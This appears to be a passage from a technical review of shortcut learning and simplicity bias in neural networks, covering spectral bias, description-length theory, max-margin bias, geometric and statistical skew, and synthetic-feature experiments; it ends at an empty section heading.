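Gradient descent may not be the source of the preference for simple functions if networks with random weights already favour them. In *Neural Redshift*, Damien Teney and three co-authors measured untrained networks with randomly drawn weights. They computed each network's output on a grid of inputs and scored the resulting function by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to express it, and how well it compressed.

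Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. But in networks with tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with both. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard range, reduced complexity. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased it. The number of units per layer made no difference.

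Teney and co-authors also built a network whose weights are the sizes and offsets of sine waves, so that it favours no frequency. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless on new data. If gradient descent supplied the preference for simple functions on its own, it should have helped here too. In another test, they took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that expressed a complex function. Training did not lead to a complex solution.

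That is strong evidence that the architecture matters, but it doesn't show that the optimiser is irrelevant. *Neural Redshift* allows that both matter, since gradient descent can reach complex functions even where they take up little of the weight space. Most of the networks it tested were also small. The two positions may overlap, because the architecture and the starting weights determine the kernel's eigenvalues at the start of training, and those eigenvalues determine the order in which gradient descent learns. Rahaman and colleagues' own results lend support to both positions. When they randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, the high-frequency waves broke down much sooner than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that high frequencies need finely tuned weights and so occupy little of the weight space.

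Image classifiers and language models share many components, so a preference for simplicity that comes from the architecture could be a common cause of shortcut learning in both. *Neural Redshift* includes a test on untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights, each of which generated 100 tokens, or pieces of text. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation functions altered their complexity much as it had in the small networks. This makes the architecture a plausible shared source of the preference, but the test does not show that it leads trained models to rely on shortcuts such as the word "not".

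### Simplicity as description length

The forecast for coloured digits is based on a theory by Marty and colleagues that treats learning as compression. In this theory, a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. The sender can state a rule first and then add only the information that the rule leaves out. The length of that addition, in bits, is the cross-entropy loss.

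Part of that cost is uncertainty that no rule could remove. It is the same for every rule, so it drops out of any comparison. What remains is the quantity that the ideal learner minimises:

total = model bits + N × excess bits per example

The excess is the average number of bits lost by using this rule instead of the best possible one. In an invented case, a background rule requires 200 bits and has an excess of 0.3 bits per example, while a bird rule requires 2,000 bits and has no excess. The totals are equal at N = (2,000 − 200) / 0.3 = 6,000 examples.

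The formula may also explain why pretraining helps. If a network has already learned about birds from other photographs, the bird rule takes fewer bits to describe. If the description shrank to 800 bits, the switch would come at 2,000 images instead of 6,000. Marty and colleagues propose this as a reason for pretraining but didn't test it.

In the first version of the coloured-digit experiment, colour agreed with the label in 75% of the images, and the digit determined the label completely. The theory also treats half-learned rules as candidates, such as one that picks up only the rough strokes of a digit, because they take fewer bits than the full rule. The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976 and lay close to the line of exact agreement. Closeness to that line is a harder test than correlation, because predictions that were all ten times too large would correlate just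 as well.

In the second version, which had watermarks, more data made the networks less reliable. Each image came from one of two environments with opposite links between colour and label, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The digit gave the correct label 85% of the time. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment, but a network could use it only after memorising 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. Together, the colour and the watermark determined every label.

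The digit rule is much easier to learn, but it leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per image, so the total uncertainty grows with the number of images. As the amount of data increased, the networks' reliance on the digit rose, peaked at intermediate amounts, and then fell as they began using the watermarks instead. Adding more watermark patterns delayed this shift.

To extend the invented bird example in the same way, suppose some labels are wrong depending on who took the photograph, and a network can identify the photographer from faint marks left by the camera. A rule that uses both the bird and the photographer takes 12,000 bits and leaves no excess. The bird rule now leaves an excess of 0.05 bits per image, and the background rule leaves 0.35.

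| Training images | Background (bits) | Bird (bits) | Bird and photographer (bits) | Rule with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 2,050 | 12,000 | background |
| 50,000 | 17,700 | 4,500 | 12,000 | bird |
| 500,000 | 175,200 | 27,000 | 12,000 | bird and photographer |

The network would use the bird alone only between 6,000 and 200,000 images. With fewer images, its preference for simplicity causes the shortcut, but within this range the same preference prevents one. Attributing shortcuts to simplicity bias therefore requires specifying how much data there is and how complex the competing rules are. Collecting more data of the same kind could remove a shortcut or introduce one.

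The theory has been tested only narrowly so far. Marty and colleagues used one small architecture, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because measuring the description length of each cue takes so much computation. Their candidate rules use separate features, although a real network can combine them. The formula also has no term for training time, so it can't explain why the Waterbirds network came to rely less on the background during training while the number of images stayed the same. Spectral bias can help explain that change.

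### Whether the definitions rank features alike

The measures largely agree that colour is simpler than digit shape. In *Neural Redshift*'s version of the task, the label is a linear function of colour but a more complex function of the digit. A colour shortcut ranked above the correct labelling on the kernel measure, and Marty and colleagues found that colour takes fewer bits to learn. More generally, the three scores in *Neural Redshift* correlated closely across architectures. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on the seven-input functions and found that all of them correlated but differed in which regularities they could detect.

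Another definition, from Morwani and colleagues, calls a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the rest of the input would also be enough to classify the examples. One can test this by combining those few directions from one image with everything else from another. The output should stay close to the output for the first image. They prove that, under certain conditions, training a very wide network with one hidden layer converges on a network that uses only one input coordinate if that coordinate separates the classes at a single threshold and all the others need a more complicated boundary. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds depended on only a few directions in this way.

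*Neural Redshift* includes an arithmetic task that is simple by some definitions and complex by another. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The rule depends on only one direction in the input, the sum, so it is as simple as possible when measured by the number of directions. A very short program can compute it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is also low. But the label flips back and forth as the sum increases, faster for smaller divisors, so the rule is complex when measured by response frequency.

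ReLU networks learned the version with divisor 10. On the higher-frequency versions, they reached perfect accuracy on the training data but failed on new examples. Frequency predicted this difficulty, while the length of the shortest program did not. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once Teney and co-authors had tuned the scale of the networks' signals, so which frequencies are easy to learn also depends on the architecture. Marty and colleagues' measure avoids part of this problem by counting how many examples a particular network needs, but "simple" then means "quick for this network to learn".

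The theories do not agree on whether texture or shape is simpler for a network to learn. Spectral bias can't rank the two until someone measures the response frequency of the rules based on them. The closest to a direct measurement is still Hermann and Lampinen's test of untrained networks, in which shape ranked ahead of texture.

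## Theories in which shortcuts need no simplicity advantage

A network can rely on a shortcut, such as an image's background, that is no simpler than the core feature. When the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, even the most accurate classifier uses the background, so this reliance requires no bias in the learner. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the background is no longer needed for the best accuracy, yet trained networks still use it.

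### Memorising as few examples as possible

Giving rare groups more weight in the loss can remove the statistical reason to use a shortcut, because the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) did this with models of many sizes in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female, the narrowest network scored 74.4% on its worst group. The networks wide enough to fit every training example scored below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, the best small model scored 73.4% on its worst group, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 57.6%.

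An *overparameterised* model is one that can fit every training example. It can do this by memorising the examples its main rule gets wrong, so the number it has to memorise is what matters. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, each attribute appeared as 100 noisy numbers, and the core numbers had 100 times the noise variance of the spurious ones. A rule based on the spurious numbers fails on the 300 examples that contradict the correlation, while a rule that averages the core numbers fails on about 16% of all examples, or nearly 480. The spurious rule therefore needs less memorising, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two attributes as equally easy to learn. When half the examples contradicted the correlation, the spurious rule lost this advantage, and larger models did better on the worst group.

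The preference for memorising less comes from a known property of gradient descent. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let a linear classifier output a weighted sum of the input values. The *margin* on an example is the label multiplied by the output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Once every margin is positive, enlarging all the weights always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the weights keep growing. Their direction, however, approaches that of the classifier that solves

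minimise ‖w‖² subject to margin ≥ 1 on every training example

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and its square root, ‖w‖, is their norm. The solution is the *max-margin* classifier, which separates the training points by the widest gap. The tendency to approach it is called *max-margin bias*.

In a linear model with extra noise inputs for memorising, each memorised example adds to ‖w‖². Sagawa and colleagues proved that ‖w‖² grows with the number of exceptions if the model relies on the spurious feature alone, but with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on a noisy core feature alone. Giving the rare groups more weight does not change the solution, because every example must meet the same margin condition whatever its weight, but discarding common examples does. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data scored 84.9% on its worst group.

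### Tasks that should be easy

The core feature in that theory is noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know why classifiers also fail when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so they defined a class of easy tasks by five constraints, each of which rules out a more obvious reason for failure.

| Constraint | Failure that it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core feature fully determines the label | The spurious feature supplies information that the core feature lacks |
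| The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing | Test animals are harder to see, for example because something hides part of them |
| For a given label, the two features are independent | The features have a neat geometric relationship in training that later breaks |
| The spurious feature takes only two values in training | Many weak spurious features add up to a perfect predictor |
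| The two features occupy separate inputs | The classifier cannot use the core feature without also picking up the spurious one |

In one theory, a linear rule based on the core feature separates the classes, while the spurious feature agrees with the label only some of the time. If the core feature is a bird and the spurious feature is the background, the background is less predictive than the bird, and a rule based on the background has no fewer linear pieces than one based on the bird.

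In the smallest such task, the bird's shape and the background are each +1 or −1. The shape always equals the label, while the background equals it with probability p. The margin is the shape weight plus the background weight when the two features agree, and the shape weight minus the background weight when they conflict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the margins are 1.4 and 0.2. With weights of 1 and 0, which have the same norm, both margins are 1. A max-margin classifier maximises the smallest margin, so it puts no weight on the background, however strong the correlation is.

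### Geometric skew

Real data differ from the four points because some examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit handwritten digits or small photographs grows with the number of examples. They suspect, but did not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. The small group of examples whose labels contradict the background therefore takes a smaller norm to fit than the whole dataset. They call this difference *geometric skew*.

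Suppose the shape value ranges from −1 to +1, always has the correct sign, and is close to zero when the bird is hard to make out. Among the many birds on their usual background, the hardest has a value of 0.2 in the direction of its label. The few birds on the unusual background are all clear, with a value of 1. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest bird a margin of 1. Weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background also give every bird a margin of at least 1, and their norm is 1.8 instead of 5. The max-margin classifier therefore uses both features, and it would mislabel the hardest bird if that bird were on the other background.

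The general result depends on a ratio r, the norm needed to fit the minority by the core feature divided by the norm needed to fit everyone by it. For a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1, the max-margin classifier satisfies approximately

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious feature ≤ 1/r − 1

In the bird example, r is 1/5, so the lower bound is 0.11 and the upper bound is 4. These bounds are loose, but as the size of the minority approaches zero, so does r, and the lower bound rises towards 1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

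Nagarajan and colleagues ran a test on medical data using a feature with no obvious advantage in simplicity. The task was to predict obesity from 20 measurements and habits, all scaled to the same range. They chose training examples so that use of public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A max-margin classifier trained on these examples scored 99.5% on test cases where transport use agreed with the label and 57.2% where it did not. The same kind of classifier made no errors when trained on the original data.

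The same geometry can cause OOD failure when the obvious cue has no correlation with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues randomly tinted 18,000 pictures of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish. When every test picture was greenish, a ResNet lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. The blue and green channels held copies of the same picture at different strengths. Subtracting one channel from the other gives a usable picture for bluish images and its negative for greenish ones, so a rule based on the difference fits most of the training data but fails on the test images. Checking only for a correlation between colour and species would not reveal this shortcut.

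### Statistical skew

On the four points, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent converges to it extremely slowly. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first steps follow the average association between each feature and the label, which adds weight to the background in proportion to 2p − 1. The gradients shrink as the margins grow, so later steps do little to correct this weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause *statistical skew* because it depends on how many examples fall in each group rather than on where the points lie.

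For the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, they solve the equations exactly. After training time t, starting from zero weights,

shape weight + background weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

shape weight − background weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, the ratio of background weight to shape weight starts near 0.8, falls to 0.26 at t = 100 and 0.13 at t = 10,000, and is still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, while the background weight levels off at about 1.1. Since the ratio stays below 1, the classifier labels all four points correctly throughout. This kind of skew therefore does harm only if the test data also make the background stronger or the bird harder to see.

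Ordinary training data contain both skews, so to separate them Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each digit in a dataset, one with a spurious signal that agreed with the label and one with a signal that contradicted it. This balanced dataset has neither skew. They then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same, and any extra reliance on the signal must come from the group sizes. The network trained on the duplicated data was less robust than the one trained on the balanced data. A ResNet trained on small photographs gave the same result, though even the network trained on the balanced photographs was not fully robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

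In the easy tasks, linear classifiers do not use the spurious feature when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that "there is no one unique mechanism by which classifiers fail", even in the simplest tasks.

### A perfect core feature at near-zero loss

The geometric result guarantees some weight on the background, but not enough to make a classifier worse than guessing. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a classifier that was worse than guessing even though it was not overparameterised. Each example has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which equals the label of +1 or −1. Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time in training. The other 298 are random noise.

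A linear model trained on 1,000 examples until its loss was about one billionth made no training errors, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on the others. The model had used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

The explanation is again that relying on the shortcut allows a smaller norm. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, so the model has to memorise them. It can do so by setting the noise weights in proportion to those examples' own noise. Memorising one example this way raises its margin in proportion to 298, but typically disturbs any other example's margin only in proportion to the square root of 298,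 or about 17. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with noise gives a smaller norm than any classifier that relies more on the core feature, if exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The proof also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not require an overparameterised model.

Their remedy is to make margins equal instead of wide. The core feature can give every example the same margin, but the shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others. With fewer inputs than examples, noise cannot even out the differences exactly, so the only linear classifier with uniform margins uses the core feature alone. Puli and colleagues proposed four loss functions that favour such solutions. One adds a penalty on the squared output to the usual loss:

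loss = cross-entropy + λ × output²

Very large margins now raise the loss more than they lower it. The other three also make the loss rise once a margin passes a certain point. On the artificial task, the linear models trained with these losses had perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

Puli and colleagues also tested them on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments where the label "toxic" correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The researchers used group labels, where available, only to choose settings such as the learning rate.

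| Dataset | Cross-entropy, with group labels | Four new losses, with group labels | Cross-entropy, without | Four new losses, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the cross-entropy result on CelebA with group labels varied by 9.4 points. Still, the direction is the same in every comparison and fits the theory. This does not prove the theory, because other researchers had already derived the penalty on squared outputs from a different account, in which a feature learned early leaves little gradient for the others.

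Tuning only the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that high values of both keep training unstable enough to stop margins from growing apart. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead proposes that the cause lies in the gradients from examples that a network misclassifies because they contradict the shortcut.

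### Penalties on large weights

Regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, allows a more exact analysis. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear models trained to minimise the squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖². In their setting, the label depends only on the core feature and noise, and the background is correlated with the core feature. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they pair one image's background with an unrelated object and calculate how the model's output varies with the original image's label.

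Without a penalty on the weights, and with enough data, reliance on the background averages zero. A penalty creates this reliance because two moderate weights can incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the true weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.6, the best weights are 0.5 on the core feature and 0.25 on the background. Neither feature is larger or simpler than the other, and the background adds no information once the core feature is known.

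The penalty often helps because it reduces the error caused by noise in a limited sample. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error is in a range where the model's reliance on the background is positive and still increases with the penalty. A developer who tuned the penalty on an ordinary test set would therefore choose a model that uses the background.

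Two-layer networks in their experiments relied on the background even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analysed a model that trains only its last layer and leaves the others random. With far more weights than training examples, this model behaves like a linear regression with a penalty, even when the explicit penalty λ is zero. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function. It was about 0.05 with tanh units and 0.005 with nearly linear ones. Reliance on the background almost disappeared with the nearly linear units.

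### Whether a wide margin is a kind of simplicity

Someone who blames simplicity bias could reply that a classifier with small weights *is* a simple one. There is something to this. Small weights limit how fast a ReLU network's output can vary, as Rahaman and colleagues proved, and a rule with fewer memorised exceptions has a shorter description. Some theorists already use the word in this broad way. Bombari and Mondelli measure a background's simplicity by how far its variation is concentrated in a few directions, and they could reduce a model's reliance on the backgrounds of boats and trucks by spreading that variation out. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the name "simplicity bias condition" to the inequality

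strength of spurious feature × (2α − 1) > strength of core feature

where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The task that Puli and colleagues built satisfies it easily, since 10 × 0.8 is 8 and the core feature has a strength of 1.

If a feature's strength counts as simplicity, its simplicity depends on the units it is measured in. Multiplying the shortcut by ten reduces the weight that the rule needs, but it doesn't change the number of linear pieces in the rule or which examples the rule gets right. Texture might be a stronger feature, for instance because it covers more pixels than an outline does, but that wouldn't by itself mean that a rule based on texture is less complex.

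Small norm is also a property of a whole solution, not of a single feature. Using a background can keep the norm small when few examples contradict it, but not when half of them do. Establishing that texture is simpler than shape therefore requires calculating the norms on the actual training set, not just examining the two features. For linear models, Nagarajan and colleagues can do this without circular reasoning by measuring the norm for the core feature before adding a spurious one. For deep networks, they found no well-defined margin and used the distance that the weights travel during training as a substitute.

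Statistical skew does not fit the reply. On the four points, the smallest-norm classifier ignores the background, and reliance on the background persists because training has not yet reached that classifier. A stronger preference for small weights would help, so Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, as a remedy. On the task with the enlarged shortcut, Puli and colleagues found that a tiny penalty on the weights raised accuracy to about 50%, but larger penalties lowered it below its level with no penalty. If the same change reduces one kind of shortcut reliance and increases another, the two kinds are unlikely to come from one process.

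The reply therefore keeps the common-cause claim by weakening it. If simplicity can mean few linear pieces, low frequency, a short description or a small norm, almost any solution that training reaches will be simple in some sense, and the claim will do little more than give these failures a shared name. To keep the claim substantive, its defenders would have to choose one definition of simplicity and accept that some shortcuts do not meet it.

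Simplicity can still matter when the shortcut is the simpler rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the correct label depends on whether two inputs match, which no straight boundary can capture, but a linear shortcut is also available. Its theory shows that a two-layer network starts to learn both rules, but the shortcut eventually suppresses the correct one if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The optimiser can affect how strongly a network prefers the simpler rule. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, on a task with a simple spurious rule and a more complex core rule. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the spurious rule, while those trained with Adam learned more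 of the core rule.

Max-margin bias may depend less on the choice of optimizer, since theorists have proved similar results for Adam. It applies to text as well as images, and the losses designed to counter it improved worst-group accuracy on both. It is therefore a candidate for a common cause, at least of reliance on spurious correlations. Puli and colleagues did not test whether the same losses make image classifiers rely less on texture.

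## Experiments with artificial features of known difficulty

When a network classifies a photograph of a bird by its background, the background may be simpler than the bird, larger, or a better guide to the label, and researchers can't tell which from the photograph. Several groups have therefore built artificial data in which they set how hard each feature is to learn and how reliably it predicts the label. They then train networks and check which feature the networks use. This avoids the circularity problem, because the networks could turn out to use the harder feature. However, the groups have defined "hard" in different ways.

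### Straight cuts and slabs

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. Their simplest feature is a number that lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a *slab* feature, the number line is divided into intervals, called slabs, that alternate between the classes. A feature with five slabs needs four cuts, and one with seven needs six. Each of these features alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

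In the main experiments, each example had 50 features, one of them simpler than the other 49. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random so that no single input corresponded to a feature. After training, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps the same range of values. The table gives the networks' scores after shuffling, where 1.0 means a network separates the two classes perfectly and 0.5 is chance. The last row is from a version of the experiment that used images.

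| Simplest feature | Other features | Score after shuffling the simplest | Score after shuffling all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 features with five slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five slabs | 49 features with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photographed object | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest feature alone. Neither kind of feature in the second row is linear, so the preference isn't only for straight boundaries. With one linear feature and 249 slab features, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear one. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs from the same number of examples, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the dropout rate or the scale of the starting weights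 made no difference to the preference for the simplest feature.

When all the features were equally simple, with five slabs each, separately trained networks relied on different ones, and averaging the predictions of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20%. When the data contained a single simple feature that predicted the correct label only 75% of the time, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten of them left accuracy at 75%.

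Shah and colleagues proved that the preference for the simpler feature must appear in a small version of the problem. Each example has a linear feature equal to the label (+1 or −1), a three-slab feature, and many inputs of random noise. The slab feature is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the other. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained with the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example's margin is large enough. After a fixed number of gradient steps, it classifies almost all new examples correctly, and its slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. With d inputs, its weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d or more (√d is 100 for 10,000 inputs).

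A likely reason is that the slab feature averages zero in both classes, so it is uncorrelated with the label and the first gradient steps don't learn it. By the time the network could begin to learn it, the network has already eliminated most of the loss using the linear feature.

A network that used both features would separate the classes by a wider gap, so max-margin bias doesn't explain this result. The two theories need not conflict, because the proofs of max-margin bias concern very long training and this theorem covers a few steps. In most of the experiments, training ended after 500 passes through the data or once the loss fell below 0.01. The preference may not depend on gradient descent. Şirin and colleagues cite a study of the same example in which the simple solution took up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one. Training methods that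 don't use gradients also favoured the simple solution.

Slab features are unusual among hard features because Shah and colleagues gave the two classes the same mean and variance on them, so a network cannot use either statistic to tell the classes apart. The shape of a real object is probably easier to start learning, since even a rough outline helps distinguish a bird from a boat. Networks may therefore ignore slabs more completely than they would ignore shape.

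### Digits paired with objects

To bring the test closer to ordinary images, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. The team trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

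*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reproduces the finding, with accuracy of 48.05% when the digits were randomised and 99.85% when the objects were randomised. A training penalty designed to optimise simplicity left both figures almost unchanged.

This test is less decisive than the one with slabs. A network can reach 100% accuracy using only the digits and, in practice, 95.4% using only the photographs, so one that relies on the digits alone loses no accuracy on matching test data. The digits are plainly easier, but calling them "simpler" is a judgement, whereas with slabs the difference in simplicity follows from the construction.

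Two later studies suggest that the networks do not disregard the photographs completely. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on these pairs do respond to the photographs when reduced to their top-ranked components. They may therefore learn something about the objects that their normal output doesn't show. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes activation functions optimised to steer a network towards one half of the image or the other. With these functions, networks could favour the photograph, although with enough training they still came to rely mainly on the digit. Shah and colleagues had seen no effect on slab data when they swapped one standard activation function for another, so testing only standard functions may make the preference look more fixed than it is.

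### A simple feature that is sometimes wrong

If networks relied on features only according to how well they predict the label, they should use a complex, perfectly predictive feature over a simple, unreliable one. Shah and colleagues tested this by making the linear feature uninformative on 10% of examples, so that a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate. The other 49 features each had seven slabs and predicted the label perfectly.

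The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes and, for each size, chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings. These networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Shuffling the linear feature lowered their accuracy to chance, so they were not using the slabs. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when given only the slab features. The preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, even on data from the training distribution. The networks also scored at least 98.4% on their training data, so they had memorised many of the examples that the linear feature could not decide.

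The description-length theory from Marty and colleagues can be used to judge how strong this preference is. The linear feature leaves one bit of uncertainty on a tenth of the examples, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. An ideal learner would switch to a slab feature if learning it took fewer than about 4,000 extra bits. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many it takes. If it takes fewer, these networks preferred simplicity more strongly than the theory predicts.

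Using these experiments to explain poor OOD generalization requires the further premise that the spurious features in real data are the simple ones. Shah and colleagues call this premise a hypothesis, and they "conjecture" that their findings extend to other datasets and domains. Artificial data can't test the premise, because the experimenter decides which feature is simple. The experiments establish only that if a background is much simpler than a bird for a given network, the network may rely on the background even when the bird predicts the label better.

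### What a network can already extract

In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, trained networks tended to rely on the features that were easiest to recover from an untrained network. Training could also make useful information harder to recover. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape was harder to recover from two layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after training than before.

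Hermann and Lampinen also set an easy, less reliable feature against a hard, more reliable one. Each example was a string of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits. The hard feature depended on how the other 16 combined, so it could not be inferred from any single digit. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's agreement between 50% and 100%.

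The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was close to useless, so it was able to learn the hard feature. By the time the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one still predicted the label better. However, the network had only 256 training examples, which favours any feature that takes few examples to learn. With more data, the easy feature might have had to be more predictive before the network switched to it.

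Earlier training also affects which features are easy for a network. Shah and colleagues trained a network on seven-slab features, then replaced one that the network wasn't using with a linear feature and continued training. The network still used slab features to some extent but began to use the linear feature as well. When they mixed the pretrained weights with at least an equal share of random ones before the second round of training, the network came to rely on the linear feature alone. Pretraining on complex features thus weakened the preference for the simple one without removing it.

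A network's internal activations can be a misleading guide to which features it relies on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy and a hard feature separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks got both right on every new example, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

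A researcher who looked only at that layer would conclude that the network relied mostly on the easy feature, even though it computed both equally well. Hermann and Lampinen avoided this mistake in their experiment with strings of zeros and ones by making one feature uninformative at a time and measuring the network's accuracy. Their results on images, which depend on recovering features from layers, are weaker evidence about which features the networks used.

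### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary how easily a network could extract a feature without changing how well the feature predicted the label. They gave each example two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ reduces the overlap between the classes and so raises predictivity. The sign of the number gives the right label 84% of the time when μ = 1 and 69% of the time when μ = 0.5.

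Next, they multiplied each number by a factor a, its availability, and spread it along a random direction across 100 inputs. Raising a strengthens the feature's signal in the input without changing its predictivity or the simplicity of the boundary, which is still one straight cut. This tests a preference for strong signals. The slab experiment tested a preference for simple boundaries, because its features had the same range of values and differed in the shape of the boundary.

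Hermann and colleagues tested each classifier on 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, including many in which the features disagree. They scored its reliance on the shortcut from −1, for a classifier that follows only the core feature, to +1, for one that follows only the shortcut. A network's shortcut bias is its reliance score minus the optimal classifier's.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. At a fixed availability ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

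Hermann and colleagues also tried a manipulation closer to the usual idea of complexity, passing the core feature through several random nonlinear layers, which the network had to undo to recover the feature. When the two features had equal amplitude, networks preferred the shortcut, which had not passed through these layers.

### A rule for which feature wins

To explain these results, Hermann and colleagues analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel. They asked how quickly the pattern of the network's output changes when one rescales a feature slightly, and called this the network's sensitivity to the feature. For a ReLU network,

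sensitivity to feature 1 − sensitivity to feature 2 has the same sign as (a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)²

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and class mean. Suppose the shortcut has an availability of 4 and a class mean of 0.5, while the core feature has an availability of 1 and a class mean of 1. The products are 2 and 1, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut, although the shortcut predicts the label correctly 69% of the time and the core feature 84%. If the shortcut's availability were below 2, the network would be more sensitive to the core feature. When the class means are equal, the network is always more sensitive to the more available feature.

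The derivation treats the network as infinitely wide, assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their average, and approximates the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic formula. The rule agrees with the direction of the biases in the experiments, but it can't explain why they were so large. The two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivative, so the difference between them is extremely small for small changes in scale.

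### Why the linear networks were unbiased

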